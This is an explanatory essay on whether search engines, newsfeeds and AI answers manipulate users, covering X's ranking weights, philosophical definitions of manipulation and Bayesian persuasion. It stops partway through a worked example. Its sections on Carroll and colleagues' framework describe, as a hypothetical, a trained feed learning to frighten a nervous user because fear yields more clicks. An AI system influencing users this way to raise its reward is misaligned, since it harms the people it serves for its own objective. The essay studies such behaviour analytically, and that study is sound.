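# Manipulation through search engines and newsfeeds: when informing users becomes manipulating them

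## How search engines, newsfeeds and AI answers decide what people see

A search engine finds web documents that match the words a user types. A newsfeed, or feed, is a continuous list of posts or stories that software chooses for one user without a typed query. Both are ranking systems, meaning software that scores items and so determines which ones a person sees and in what order. A newer product, the AI answer, is text that a language model writes in reply to a question, often from web pages retrieved a moment earlier. It appears above the list of links or replaces it.

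Search engines, newsfeeds and AI answers all influence the people who use them, and critics regularly accuse the companies that run them of manipulation. Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, but roughly, it is influence that is wrongful because of how it works on a person. Persuasion, in contrast, gives people reasons they can see and weigh. Whether an accusation of manipulation is justified depends a good deal on how these systems decide what to show.

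### How a feed ranks posts

X (formerly Twitter) publishes much of its ranking code, so its "For You" feed is the easiest large feed to follow step by step. X (2026) describes the process in the notes to its May release.

The software first gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from other accounts. To find the rest, one neural network turns the user's past activity into a list of numbers, and another does the same for every post. The software picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. It then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

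Then comes prediction. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, takes in the user's history and estimates, for every remaining post, the probability of fifteen different actions. Most are forms of engagement, meaning measured user actions such as liking, replying, sharing, clicking or lingering. Four are signs of annoyance: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

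$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

The weights are positive for welcome actions and negative for unwelcome ones. The software then lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly and adjusts the scores of strangers' posts. It sorts the list, keeps the top, removes spam and violent material, and displays what is left with advertisements mixed in.

Large feeds usually score posts by a weighted sum of predicted user actions, though most operators keep their weights private. X writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and relies on the transformer to determine relevance, but the operator still chooses the weights, whether staff set them by hand or by experiment. The formula has no term for whether a post is true, or whether the user will be glad an hour later to have read it. It also scores posts one at a time. X designed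 the transformer so that no candidate's score depends on the other candidates, which makes scores consistent and easy to reuse. As a result, ten posts by ten authors, all arguing the same side of a question, can each earn a high score, and nothing in this step detects that the list is one-sided.

### One weight changes and two posts swap places

On 13 August 2026 X added its working weights to the public code. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reported that copying a post's link counted forty times as much as liking it. By early December the ratio had fallen to about 28, with a like worth 0.708 and a copied link 20, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release of the code. The weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, with three other values in between.

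That last change is enough to reorder a feed. Suppose the top place could go to either post A, an angry attack on a local politician, or post B, a report on how the council voted. The probabilities here are invented, but the weights are the ones Mick lists.

| Predicted action | Weight | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 | 10% | 20% |
| Copy the link | 20 | 5% | 2% |
| "Not interested" | −43.2, later −55.72 | 1.2% | 0.2% |

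With the August weight on "not interested", and the other two held at their December values, post A scores 0.071 + 1.000 − 0.518 = 0.552 and post B scores 0.142 + 0.400 − 0.086 = 0.455, so the attack (A) ranks above the council report (B). With the December weight, A falls to 0.402 and B only to 0.430, so the council report ranks first. The posts and the user are the same in both cases, and nobody at X looked at either post. Likes, which users can see and probably think about most, had little effect. B was twice as likely as A to get a like, but this gained it only 0.07 relative to A.

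It would be odd to call the December order manipulative just because someone at X changed a number to produce it. The change arguably helps users by giving more weight to their own complaints. It would be just as odd to call the August order neutral.

Earlier weights strongly favoured conversation. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from a research centre at New York University, relays one reading of the code that Twitter released in 2023, in which a like was worth half a retweet, a reply 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered 75. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* adds that platforms adjust such weights frequently, and that Twitter had already updated the file once since releasing it. A judgement of a feed based on its weights therefore applies only to the date of those weights.

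### Search starts from a question

Unlike a newsfeed, a search engine responds to a query in which the user says what they want. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (Coghlan, Chia and colleagues, 2025) divides the software into four parts. A crawler finds documents on the web and copies them into a collection. An index makes it quick to look up which documents contain which words. A ranker orders the documents by their likely relevance to the query, and an interface takes the query and shows the results.

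Search engines traditionally rank documents mainly by matching words. A document that uses the query's words more often is more likely to be about the topic, and a rare word is better evidence than a common one. In the textbook version, a word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio between the total number of documents and the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million documents, a word found in 100 of them gets a weight of 4 (using base 10) and a word found in 100,000 gets a weight of 1. Engines also use other evidence, such as how recent a page is, the standing of its author or institution, and how many other pages link to it. Links are the basis of PageRank, the method that made Google famous.

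Outsiders can check whether search results are relevant. If a query about vaccine side effects brings up pages about holidays, the engine has failed by its own standard. But relevance alone rarely determines the order of results, because thousands of pages may be about the right topic. Operators therefore tune their rankers against the judgements of human raters, and Google gives its raters 168 pages of instructions. Coghlan and colleagues conclude that engines will carry certain biases by design, depending on what the instructions reward and how individual raters interpret them. These biases matter because readers show position bias, a tendency to open and trust items near the top because of their position.

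Advertisers buy labelled places on the search results page, and in principle their payments do not affect the unpaid results. Huamani (2026) reported in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* that Google's search and other advertising brought in $63.3 billion between July and September 2026. Advertisements are less separate in a feed, because the operator places them between posts in the same scrolling list.

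### AI answers replace the list with a text

*Search Engines in the AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes how a system produces an AI answer. The system retrieves documents that probably bear on the question, sometimes through an ordinary search engine. It combines the question and the documents in one prompt and instructs a language model to write a self-contained answer from the documents. Citations link individual statements to the pages that are supposed to support them.

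Selection therefore happens at least twice. Retrieval picks a few pages out of the whole web, and then the model picks some of what those pages contain and puts it into its own words. The pages don't fully control the result, because language models also absorb a great deal of information in training, and developers have had limited success in making them write only from the documents in the prompt. Venkit and colleagues describe the product as two opaque systems merged into one. Readers of an AI answer can't see what the model left out, whereas even a badly slanted list of links has the rival pages a little further down.

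In *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, a May 2026 episode of the American radio programme On Point, the host asked Google's AI Mode on air whether the Supreme Court's rulings on the Voting Rights Act were good or bad for democracy. It gave short lists of arguments on both sides. The only link attached to the arguments that the rulings were bad led to an Instagram page. More familiar links, including The Washington Post and Wikipedia, appeared at the side of the screen.

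Google offers AI answers in two main forms. AI Overviews, launched in 2024, are summaries at the top of a results page, and AI Mode, which followed about a year later, works like a chatbot. Pichai (2026) reported in *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May and AI Mode had more than 1 billion. By July, Google had joined the two into a single search experience, according to *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). The Gemini app, Google's separate assistant, had 950 million monthly users then and reached 1 billion by late October, Huamani reported. *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional ones.

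These are counts of people who used a feature at some point, and they don't show how many relied on what they read. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, gave a rougher figure that bears on this, telling On Point that something like 60% of searches now end without a click to another site. Google says in response that its AI features send billions of clicks to websites every week. Both claims can be true because the total number of searches is so large.

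### Some order is unavoidable

A query can match a million pages, but a desktop screen shows only six or seven results before the user has to scroll, so a search engine has to put some pages ahead of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Search Engines and Ethics* calls search engines gatekeepers because they determine what people see first and what they never see. Jonathan Stray, who works on an open-source feed algorithm, takes the same view of feeds. In *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms* (2026), he expects that algorithms will always stand between people and what they see, and argues for building at least one good one in the open.

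A simpler ranking rule does not avoid this. A chronological feed favours whoever posts most often and whoever posted just before the user opened the app. Alphabetical order favours firms with names like AAA Plumbing. A random order favours no one in the long run, but it still puts some items ahead of others for each reader on a given day, and it would be useless for search.

Coghlan and colleagues compare search engines to human occupations. An engine built like a "customer servant" returns what matches the literal query. One built like a librarian infers what the searcher is after, partly from past reading, so someone who likes moon-landing conspiracy theories may get more of them. Both rules are well meant, but they would give the same person different pages, and a sensible person could prefer either.

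So a search engine can influence its users without manipulating them. If all influence were manipulation, every possible search engine would be manipulative, along with every newspaper front page and library shelf, and the word would no longer distinguish anything. An experiment can show that a ranking changed what people read, or even what they believed. To call that influence manipulation, researchers also need an argument about how it worked and a baseline, meaning the alternative order against which they measure the effect.

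Operators can overuse this argument, though, because the need for some order doesn't justify the particular order they chose. A newspaper editor has to put something on the front page but can still choose it in bad faith.

### Where manipulation can come from

The most familiar suspicion is that the operator deliberately adds a rule or adjusts a filter to favour a politician, a cause or one of its own products. X has faced this accusation from both political sides. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, recounts the criticism that Elon Musk, the platform's owner, increased his own reach and that of accounts close to his views, and that opposing accounts lose reach. Earlier, when Jack Dorsey ran the company, many Republican and conservative users believed that the platform was restricting them. Leibniz-HBI doubts that partial code can settle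 such disputes, because the role of X's AI model in the ranking is unclear.

X has since released more, including its weights and the code that filters posts for visibility. It is also testing a tool that lets users check whether it has restricted their posts (Bell, 2026, *X is testing a tool that will let users see...*). These steps make it easier to catch a crude rule that favours someone, but they do not show what the trained model has learned to predict about a given account's posts. Mick also found that the public code omits at least one switch in the final ranking step.

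Ranking software can manipulate users even if nobody at the company intends it. Whoever made a reply worth 27 retweets may only have wanted more conversation, but the software then promotes whatever draws replies, including insults. A system trained on engagement over months rather than minutes might score better by changing what its users want. Whether such effects are accidental or deliberate depends on what the operator knows. Once staff learn that a weight promotes insults and decide to keep it, blaming the algorithm is a much weaker excuse.

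Outsiders also game the rankings. As search engines became essential, an industry grew up to lift clients' pages in the results. On feeds, people write posts that beg for replies or shares. X has built labels for such posts and says a labelled post earns no points for the replies it is likely to get, though Mick could not confirm that the penalty is already active. Germain thinks AI answers are "surprisingly easy to manipulate", in ways that the old Google search was not. Publishing ranking code can help expose a dishonest operator, but the Knight First Amendment Institute warns that people can also use the code to game the ranking.

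These can look identical to the user. Suppose an AI answer recommends one brand of mattress over all others. The operator may have sold the recommendation. Training may have rewarded the model for confident recommendations because people like them. Or the manufacturer may have posted flattering reviews across the web, which the retrieval step then collected. An investigator would have to look for the first cause in the operator's contracts and its instructions to the model, the second in the training objective, and the third in the retrieved pages and who wrote them.

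## Choosing a test for manipulation

An investigator who knows why an AI answer recommended one brand of mattress still has to decide whether the recommendation was manipulative. Philosophers have proposed several definitions of manipulation, and an ordinary case can count as manipulation under one but not another. The choice of definition matters especially for ranking systems, because some definitions require a person who intends to mislead, and there may be no such person behind a feed trained on clicks.

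Persuasion and coercion are easier to define than manipulation. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the example of a manager at a car dealership who wants her sales team to work late. If she argues that summer shoppers come in late and bring commission, or offers overtime pay, she is persuading them, because they can weigh what she offers. If she threatens to sack anyone who refuses, she is coercing them, because she leaves them only one acceptable option. Either way, the staff know what is happening and decide for themselves. If she makes the threat but has no power to sack anyone, she is manipulating them, because they misunderstand their options.

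It is harder to say whether nudges are manipulative. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who coined the term, use it for any feature of the setting in which people choose that predictably changes what they do without forbidding any option or changing the incentives much. The standard example is putting certain foods at eye level in a cafeteria. Ranking systems nudge all the time by that definition. *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (Jesse and Jannach, 2020) catalogues 87 ways of nudging and points out that an ordinary list of recommendations already combines two of them, because it gives some options better positions and hides the options it leaves out. Strictly, a nudge must also benefit the person it steers, so airline websites that steer customers towards extras they don't need aren't nudging them. Calling a ranking a nudge therefore doesn't settle whether it manipulates.

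### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". People who gave in to a threat can explain afterwards why they acted, whereas people who learn they were manipulated realize that someone else's reasons shaped a decision that had seemed to be their own. People who notice an attempt to influence them can weigh it like any other consideration, or resist it, so the influence has to stay hidden to take the decision away from them.

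Influence can be hidden even when the information is true and the result is good. Suppose someone plans an evening of martinis and admits it is a bad idea. Friends who know this person worries about gaining weight secretly agree to share articles about the calories in alcohol on Facebook and Twitter. The person sees the articles and stays sober. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation because the friends planned the influence and hid the plan.

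Sunstein has objected that hiddenness is too difficult to define. In his view, a government that prints graphic warnings on cigarette packets shouldn't also have to explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that people can manage with reliable assumptions. A smoker can guess roughly why the picture is there. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to introduce the warnings, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers, the guess would be wrong and the influence would be hidden. This gives a workable standard for search engines. Users don't need to understand the ranking formula, but their reasonable assumptions about its purpose must be true.

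Susser and colleagues also require that the hiding be intentional and that the influence succeed. Success is hard to prove from outside, so they suggest judging "manipulative practices" instead, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. These strategies must be hidden, and they typically also exploit some weakness in how people decide and target particular individuals.

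Some manipulation, however, seems to happen in the open. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, describes Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir up emotion. She knows that the more radical people she follows are trying to provoke her, but she still comes away more resentful of the media and the left. In an older example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she cancels the trip.

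Susser and colleagues answer such cases by saying that anyone who can't resist an open influence has been coerced, and anyone who can resist but doesn't has merely acted on bad reasons. This works tolerably for the father but is strained for Marianne, since nobody coerced her and the resentment isn't a reason she accepted.

Klenk adds that if influence must go unnoticed to count as manipulation, it stops being manipulation once the victim notices it. Users would then seem to have a duty to be alert, and governments would find it easier to educate them than to restrain companies. The idea of manipulative practices answers part of this objection, because a company's strategy can count as manipulative even if one user sees through it.

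### Leading someone astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines acting manipulatively as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Beliefs should be true, and someone making a decision should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it.

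Iago's treatment of Othello is the model case. He plants suspicions, draws attention to a misplaced handkerchief and provokes unjustified jealousy, mostly without lying outright. Red herrings count as manipulation under this definition even when they are true, because they are irrelevant. Deliberately leaving out relevant facts also counts. Noggle's example is a charity that describes its good cause but not how much of the money goes on overheads and large salaries. This part of the definition is useful for judging ranking systems because they work by selecting some information and omitting the rest.

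Noggle's test for manipulation depends on what the influencer believes would be ideal for the other person. Noggle rejects objective standards as too hard to formulate, and also rejects the victim's own standards. He argues that people who direct attention to what they honestly think is important are not manipulating, just as people who say something false but believe it are not lying. This test also means that at least the influencer can always know whether the act is manipulative.

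Under this definition, a racist who stirs up racial fear and honestly believes it is warranted does not manipulate anyone. Noggle accepts this result and adds that such conduct may be even worse than manipulation. The result is still inconvenient for an assessor, because a newsfeed owner who sincerely believed that one party would ruin the country could fill the feed with attacks on it without that counting as manipulation. Barnhill avoids this problem by tying the standards to the target's self-interest, but then someone has to decide what that interest is.

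Noggle also concedes that outsiders can rarely tell what a stranger believed. It is a little easier to tell what a company believed, because its staff write things down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes Noggle's newer account, from 2025, in which manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. One such mistake is acting against one's own better judgement, as people may do when they keep scrolling at two in the morning.

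### Carelessness about reasons

According to Klenk, M acts manipulatively towards S if M aims to get S to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons that exist for doing so. The practical check is whether M would have used the method even if it had revealed no reasons.

Klenk uses the push messages of the meditation app Headspace as an example. A message is manipulative if the designers chose it because it raised use of the app, even if it happens to contain a good reason, but not if they chose it because it reminds people why they wanted to meditate. The definition doesn't require anyone to hide anything, so it covers Marianne's case and the guilt trip. It also fits feeds like X's, which score posts without regard to whether they are true.

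Critics say that this definition makes far too much of life manipulative. Klenk concedes that it covers a great many sales and much of what parents do with small children, but replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. That is consistent, but people who accuse a search engine of manipulation normally mean that it has wronged them, and under this definition they would need a second argument to show it.

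Klenk also suggests that machines may be able to influence people only by manipulating them, because they can't grasp what it is for something to be a reason. If so, every feed manipulates, and the definition can't distinguish good feeds from bad ones. The definition is more useful when applied to the company that runs the feed. A company can choose a training goal because it tracks what users find informative or because it helps sell advertising, and that difference doesn't depend on what the software can grasp.

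### Too little room for reflection

Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, counts influence as manipulative when it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's ability to reflect and deliberate before they choose. Such influence disrespects people's autonomy and dignity. It also tends to leave them worse off, since their choices may serve the manipulator's welfare instead of their own.

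Sunstein returned to the subject in the book *Manipulation* (2025), which offers a definition for the digital age. Sunstein's *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice* summarizes the definition as trickery that prevents people from exercising their capacity for deliberation, for instance by hiding crucial information or burying key terms in fine print. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) similarly defines it as influence that "does not respect" the victim's capacity for reflective choice. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein said the subject needed fresh thinking because of algorithms, AI and social media, and because platforms can keep people engaged for hours.

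Plenty of innocent influence involves hardly any reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions graphic warnings about texting while driving and dressing up for a job interview, which tells the employer almost nothing about how the candidate dresses on other days. Barnhill (2016), in a reply to Sunstein, discusses responses that are properly unreflective. Laughing at a joke, for example, shouldn't require deliberation.

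The word "sufficiently" is supposed to deal with such cases, but Susser and colleagues object that it brings in a value judgement that the definition doesn't supply. They also find a tension in Sunstein's view that hidden manipulation may be justified to stop a kidnapping. If the treatment of the kidnapper was justified, then presumably it engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as it should have, and so it wasn't manipulation.

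According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein now doubts that any precise definition captures the everyday idea of manipulation, but thinks an approximate one is enough to identify what the law should address. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen goes further and argues that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions. On this view, an influence is more manipulative the more typical features of manipulation it has, such as exploiting a weakness or lacking transparency.

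### Four features for AI systems

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) also work with features rather than settling on a definition. They describe four features on which definitions depend (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and ask how one could measure each in software.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward during training. One way to check is to draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. This incentive exists if a path leads from the system's choices to the user's state of mind, and from there to the reward. The system may never act on the incentive, perhaps because it had too little data or training. In principle, a system with random settings could also behave manipulatively without an incentive. Finding an incentive is therefore a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove manipulation.

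Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, for much the same reasons as Susser and colleagues. But users can be unaware of the formula, the training, or even that a ranking system is operating, and it is unclear which of these matters. Asking users whether they are aware provides poor evidence, because they may be wrong about how the system works and the question itself can prompt them to say yes.

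Harm means that the person would have been better off if the system had not acted as it did. To measure it, researchers need a baseline, such as a random feed, a newest-first feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all, and each could give a different answer. The choice is also political, because people's views drift anyway, and without the system they might have drifted further left or right, or become more polarised. Manipulation may not require harm at all. Making organ donation the default greatly increases the number of registered donors, mostly through inertia, and people disagree about whether that wrongs anyone.

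### What intent can mean without a mind

Ranking software has no desires, but Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about consciousness, and they insist that designers remain responsible. They want to separate systematic patterns from accidents, because systems often try random actions while they learn, and a harmful one may occur once and never again.

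Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose that a system intended an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and expected none of them to serve its goals better. This is hard to check when the software has no explicit model of the world that an engineer could inspect.

Another approach is to change the consequences of a system's behaviour, retrain it, and see whether the behaviour changes. Suppose a feed keeps showing frightening crime stories to a nervous user. Engineers could retrain the system in a simulation where fear no longer leads to more clicks later. If the crime stories disappear, the system had been showing them because frightening the user led to more clicks. If they stay, perhaps because everyone clicks on crime, the fear was a side effect. The user may be equally miserable in both cases, but only in the first did the system have anything like an intent to frighten.

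The intent can also lie with the people behind an algorithm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that tries many notifications and layouts and keeps whatever works. One can drop the requirement of intent, deny that the algorithm manipulates, say that it manipulates in a looser sense, or blame a careless designer. The last option draws on Marcia Baron, who argues that manipulation requires only the aim of getting someone to do what one wants and recklessness about how one does it.

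Baron's version looks the most practical for judging companies. A manager who orders software to increase the time users spend, and never checks how it does so, fits the description. Both the order and the lack of checks show up in company records. The software's own "intent" is still worth testing, but mainly to predict what it will do next.

### Why a changed mind is not enough

Some researchers avoid these difficulties by counting any significant change in a user's preferences as manipulation. This makes manipulation measurable. But as Carroll and colleagues point out, software that chooses the order of maths exercises is supposed to change what pupils believe.

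A test based on the size of preference shifts also misjudges journalism. Suppose a local paper reports that the mayor ignored three warnings about an unsafe bridge, and a loyal supporter decides to vote for someone else. The report would fail the test because it caused a large shift, even though the paper did its job by informing the voter. A feed that showed the same reader only praise for the mayor might cause no shift, and so would pass.

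A more careful method compares users' changes with the "natural" changes they would have gone through without the system. One version uses random recommendations to approximate having no system. This comparison keeps researchers from blaming a feed for changes that would have happened anyway, but it doesn't distinguish changes users welcome from changes they resent.

### Asking the people affected

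Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that only users can supply this distinction. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, may enjoy a film but wish they didn't. Meta-preferences can also concern the future. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recipe app that gradually changed this preference would be helping the author, while one that kept recommending mushroom-free dishes could reinforce a dislike the author doesn't want.

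People also have preferences about how they change. They mostly approve of changing through study or experience, and disapprove when an outsider changes them on purpose without permission. Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest asking for consent before showing material that is likely to shift someone's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking Facebook users how much time they would want to spend there next month, and asking after a change whether they approve of it.

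The endorsement test is a broader version of the same idea. An assessor explains the influence to users and asks whether they still accept it or the choice it led to. The test draws on Allen Wood's view that manipulation disrupts the ways of choosing that people would endorse if they thought about them clearly and without error. Susser and colleagues partly follow this view.

A serious objection is that a system that can change what people want may also change what they want to want. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could change users' meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with their approval. They regard meta-preferences as more stable than preferences, but how easily software could shift them is unknown. Someone whom a feed has turned into a zealot over two years may well say sincerely that it opened their eyes, just as someone might say of a good education.

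Asking people beforehand avoids this but leads to the opposite error, because people often refuse things they would later be right to value. Some philosophers doubt that we can compare a person's earlier and later judgements at all. It helps to ask people about the method as well as the result. A student can usually hear a full account of how a course changed their mind and still be content with the change. The zealot might be less content to learn that the software selected each story because it made similar users angry. Even so, users' approval is only weak evidence that the influence was fair, but if they object even after the influence has changed them, that is strong evidence that something went wrong.

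Operators also have a conflict of interest over some of their users' meta-preferences. A company funded by advertising has little reason to respect a user's wish to spend less time on its site. And some meta-preferences, such as a wish to become better at hating one's neighbours, don't deserve respect.

### Three cases

The definitions are easier to compare on fixed examples:

- A search engine puts its own shopping service first and doesn't say so. Staff added the rule to win customers.
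- A feed trained on clicks shows a user only true stories, all favouring one side of a dispute. Nobody at the company planned this.
- An AI answer contains only accurate sentences, but the facts in it favour one side. Staff instructed the model to select them that way and told no one.

| Test | Own shopping service first | One-sided feed | Slanted AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Manipulation | Not manipulation, for lack of intent | Manipulation |
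| Leading astray (Noggle) | Manipulation, unless staff honestly think users should look there first | Not manipulation | Manipulation, unless staff honestly think the missing facts irrelevant |
| Carelessness about reasons (Klenk) | Manipulation | Manipulation | Not manipulation, if staff chose the facts as good reasons |
| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Manipulation | Open to dispute | Probably manipulation |
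| Four features (Carroll and colleagues) | Covert; intent lies with staff; harm depends on the prices users pay | Incentive to win clicks; partly covert; intent and harm need testing | Covert; intent lies with staff; harm depends on what readers do next |
| Any preference change | Manipulation, if shoppers come to prefer it | Manipulation, if views move | Manipulation, if views move |
| Endorsement test | Probably fails | Depends on whether one asks before or after | Probably fails |

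The shopping case is the least controversial. Users assume the top result is there because it suits their query, and the company relies on that assumption. A clear label saying "our own service" would remove the problem under Susser and colleagues' test. It might not under Klenk's, since the company would still have put its service first regardless of whether users had any reason to choose it.

The definitions give different verdicts on the feed because nobody planned its slant. Susser and colleagues and Noggle require a person with an aim, and here there isn't one. It would be odd to class this feed with Iago. But suppose an internal study reveals the slant, and managers keep the training goal because it brings in clicks. They now want something from users and are reckless about how they get it, which is enough for Baron to call it manipulation. So the verdict can change once the study arrives,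 even if the feed stays the same.

The AI answer reveals a gap in Klenk's definition. Staff who pick the best true arguments for one side do reveal reasons to the reader, and may pick them for that purpose. A barrister does the same in a closing speech, but the jury knows which side is paying the barrister and hears the other side too. The reader of an AI answer assumes it is impartial. That false assumption is what makes the answer manipulative, so the hidden-influence definition explains this case best. If the slant had come from training, with no instruction from anyone, the case would resemble the feed.

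### Questions for an assessor

No single definition works well for all three cases, so an assessor should ask several questions and say which one the accusation depends on. The questions below begin with those that can be answered with the least access to the company.

1. What would a reasonable user assume about why this item is here, and is that true? This is the hidden-influence test of Susser and colleagues.
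2. Could the user stop and think before choosing, with the crucial information in view? The question is Sunstein's, and the assessor has to say how much reflection would be sufficient.
3. Which relevant facts are missing, and did anyone responsible think they were relevant? Noggle's definition depends on the second half, for which the best evidence is internal messages and the written instructions to the model.
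4. Would the operator have kept this ranking rule if it gave users no reasons at all? This is Klenk's question. A launch decision that rested only on engagement figures suggests that the answer is yes.
5. Does the system earn more reward when it changes its users, does it act on that consistently, and are users worse off than under a stated baseline? These come from Carroll and colleagues, and answering them usually takes data that only the operator has.
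6. When did the operator learn of the effect, and what did it do then? Baron's account of recklessness makes the date important.
7. Do users accept the influence once they know how it works? This is the endorsement test. Because of the problem that Ashton and Franklin raise, the assessor should put it to newcomers as well as to people who have used the system for years.

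## How true information can mislead through selection and order

In two of the three cases just compared, the one-sided feed and the slanted AI answer, every statement the user read was true. Much of the influence of ranking systems likewise comes from choosing and ordering true material that other people wrote. Economists have worked out how much such choices can influence someone who reasons perfectly and knows how the evidence was chosen, but real readers usually know much less about how it was chosen.

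### A prosecutor who never lies

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if the evidence makes guilt at least 50% likely. The prosecutor must report every result honestly but chooses what to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order.

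The judge acquits everyone if the prosecutor investigates nothing, and convicts only the guilty 30% if the prosecutor orders a perfect test. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from a deliberately imperfect test, which incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent.

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 innocent. The test incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. A defendant with an incriminating result therefore has a 30 in 60, or 50%, chance of being guilty, and the judge convicts. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge convicts when the two options are equally good. Otherwise the prosecutor would need a slightly better test.) The judge acquits the other 40, certain that they are innocent. So the judge convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor chose the test to get convictions.

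The judge has still made no mistake in reasoning. The judge believes in guilt at 50% in six cases out of ten and at 0% in the other four, and these beliefs average out to the true rate:

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3$$

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, guarantees this. It also explains why the prosecutor can't win convictions in more than 60% of cases. Every conviction requires a belief in guilt of at least 50%, and if more than 60% of cases reached that level, the average belief would exceed 30%.

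Being right on average doesn't help the judge much, though. With this test, the judge reaches the correct verdict in 70 cases out of 100, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. A judge who acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence would also be right 70 times, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation.

The trick works because the judge's decision depends on a threshold. Raising the judge's belief in the defendant's guilt from 30% to 50% wins a conviction, while lowering it to 0% does not hurt the prosecutor, because the judge would have acquitted at 30% anyway. Votes and purchases also depend on thresholds. A search company that wanted a ballot measure to pass could in principle do the same with voters who lean slightly against it, by giving some of them just enough reason to switch and letting the others become firmly opposed.

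The judge's beliefs are right on average if the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the test and the prosecutor reports its result truthfully. Kamenica and Gentzkow think these assumptions are reasonable where the law requires disclosure, or where researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. Under Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation as hidden influence, the prosecutor isn't manipulating the judge, because nothing about the influence is hidden.

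### When the judge doesn't know about the other tests

Looser rules would not help the prosecutor, whose influence depends on the judge trusting the report. A prosecutor who could announce any result would always announce "guilty", and a judge who knew this would ignore it. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) proves that, special cases aside, being bound to a test helps the sender (here, the prosecutor) exactly when the sender's best test involves chance, as this one does for innocent defendants.

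A sender can sometimes do as well without commitment. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender privately runs several copies of a test and discloses only the best result. Under certain conditions, this produces the same outcome as the prosecutor's single test, and the receiver's beliefs still obey Bayes' rule because the receiver takes this selection into account.

The prosecutor example shows what happens if the judge doesn't allow for selective reporting. Suppose a test incriminates every guilty defendant and only 5.4% of innocent ones. The prosecutor runs it ten times on each defendant, with independent errors, and reports an incriminating result if there is one. An innocent defendant has about a 43% chance of at least one incriminating result, the same three in seven as before. After an incriminating report, a judge who knows about the ten runs puts the chance of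 guilt at 50%, while a judge who thinks there was only one run puts it at 89%. Averaged over all defendants, the second judge's belief in guilt is about 53%, although only 30% are guilty.

Every report the second judge received was true, and the judge erred only because they didn't know how many results the prosecutor had to choose from. Readers of a search page are in a similar position, since they have only a vague idea of how the engine picks the first ten results.

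### Six articles in three orders

Order can have a similar effect even if the system leaves nothing out. Suppose a search for a ballot measure returns six true articles, three in favour and three against. Readers open the first with probability 0.6, and the others with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and the next section covers real click and opinion data. A reader starts at even odds that the measure is a good idea, and each article they read doubles their odds for its side. Reading only two favourable articles would bring them to odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% probability, that the measure is a good idea.

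Because doublings add up on a logarithmic scale, the expected effect of a page is easy to calculate. Add the opening probabilities of the favourable articles, subtract those of the opposing ones, and call the result $d$. The reader's expected log-odds then correspond to

$$\text{belief} = \frac{2^d}{1 + 2^d}$$

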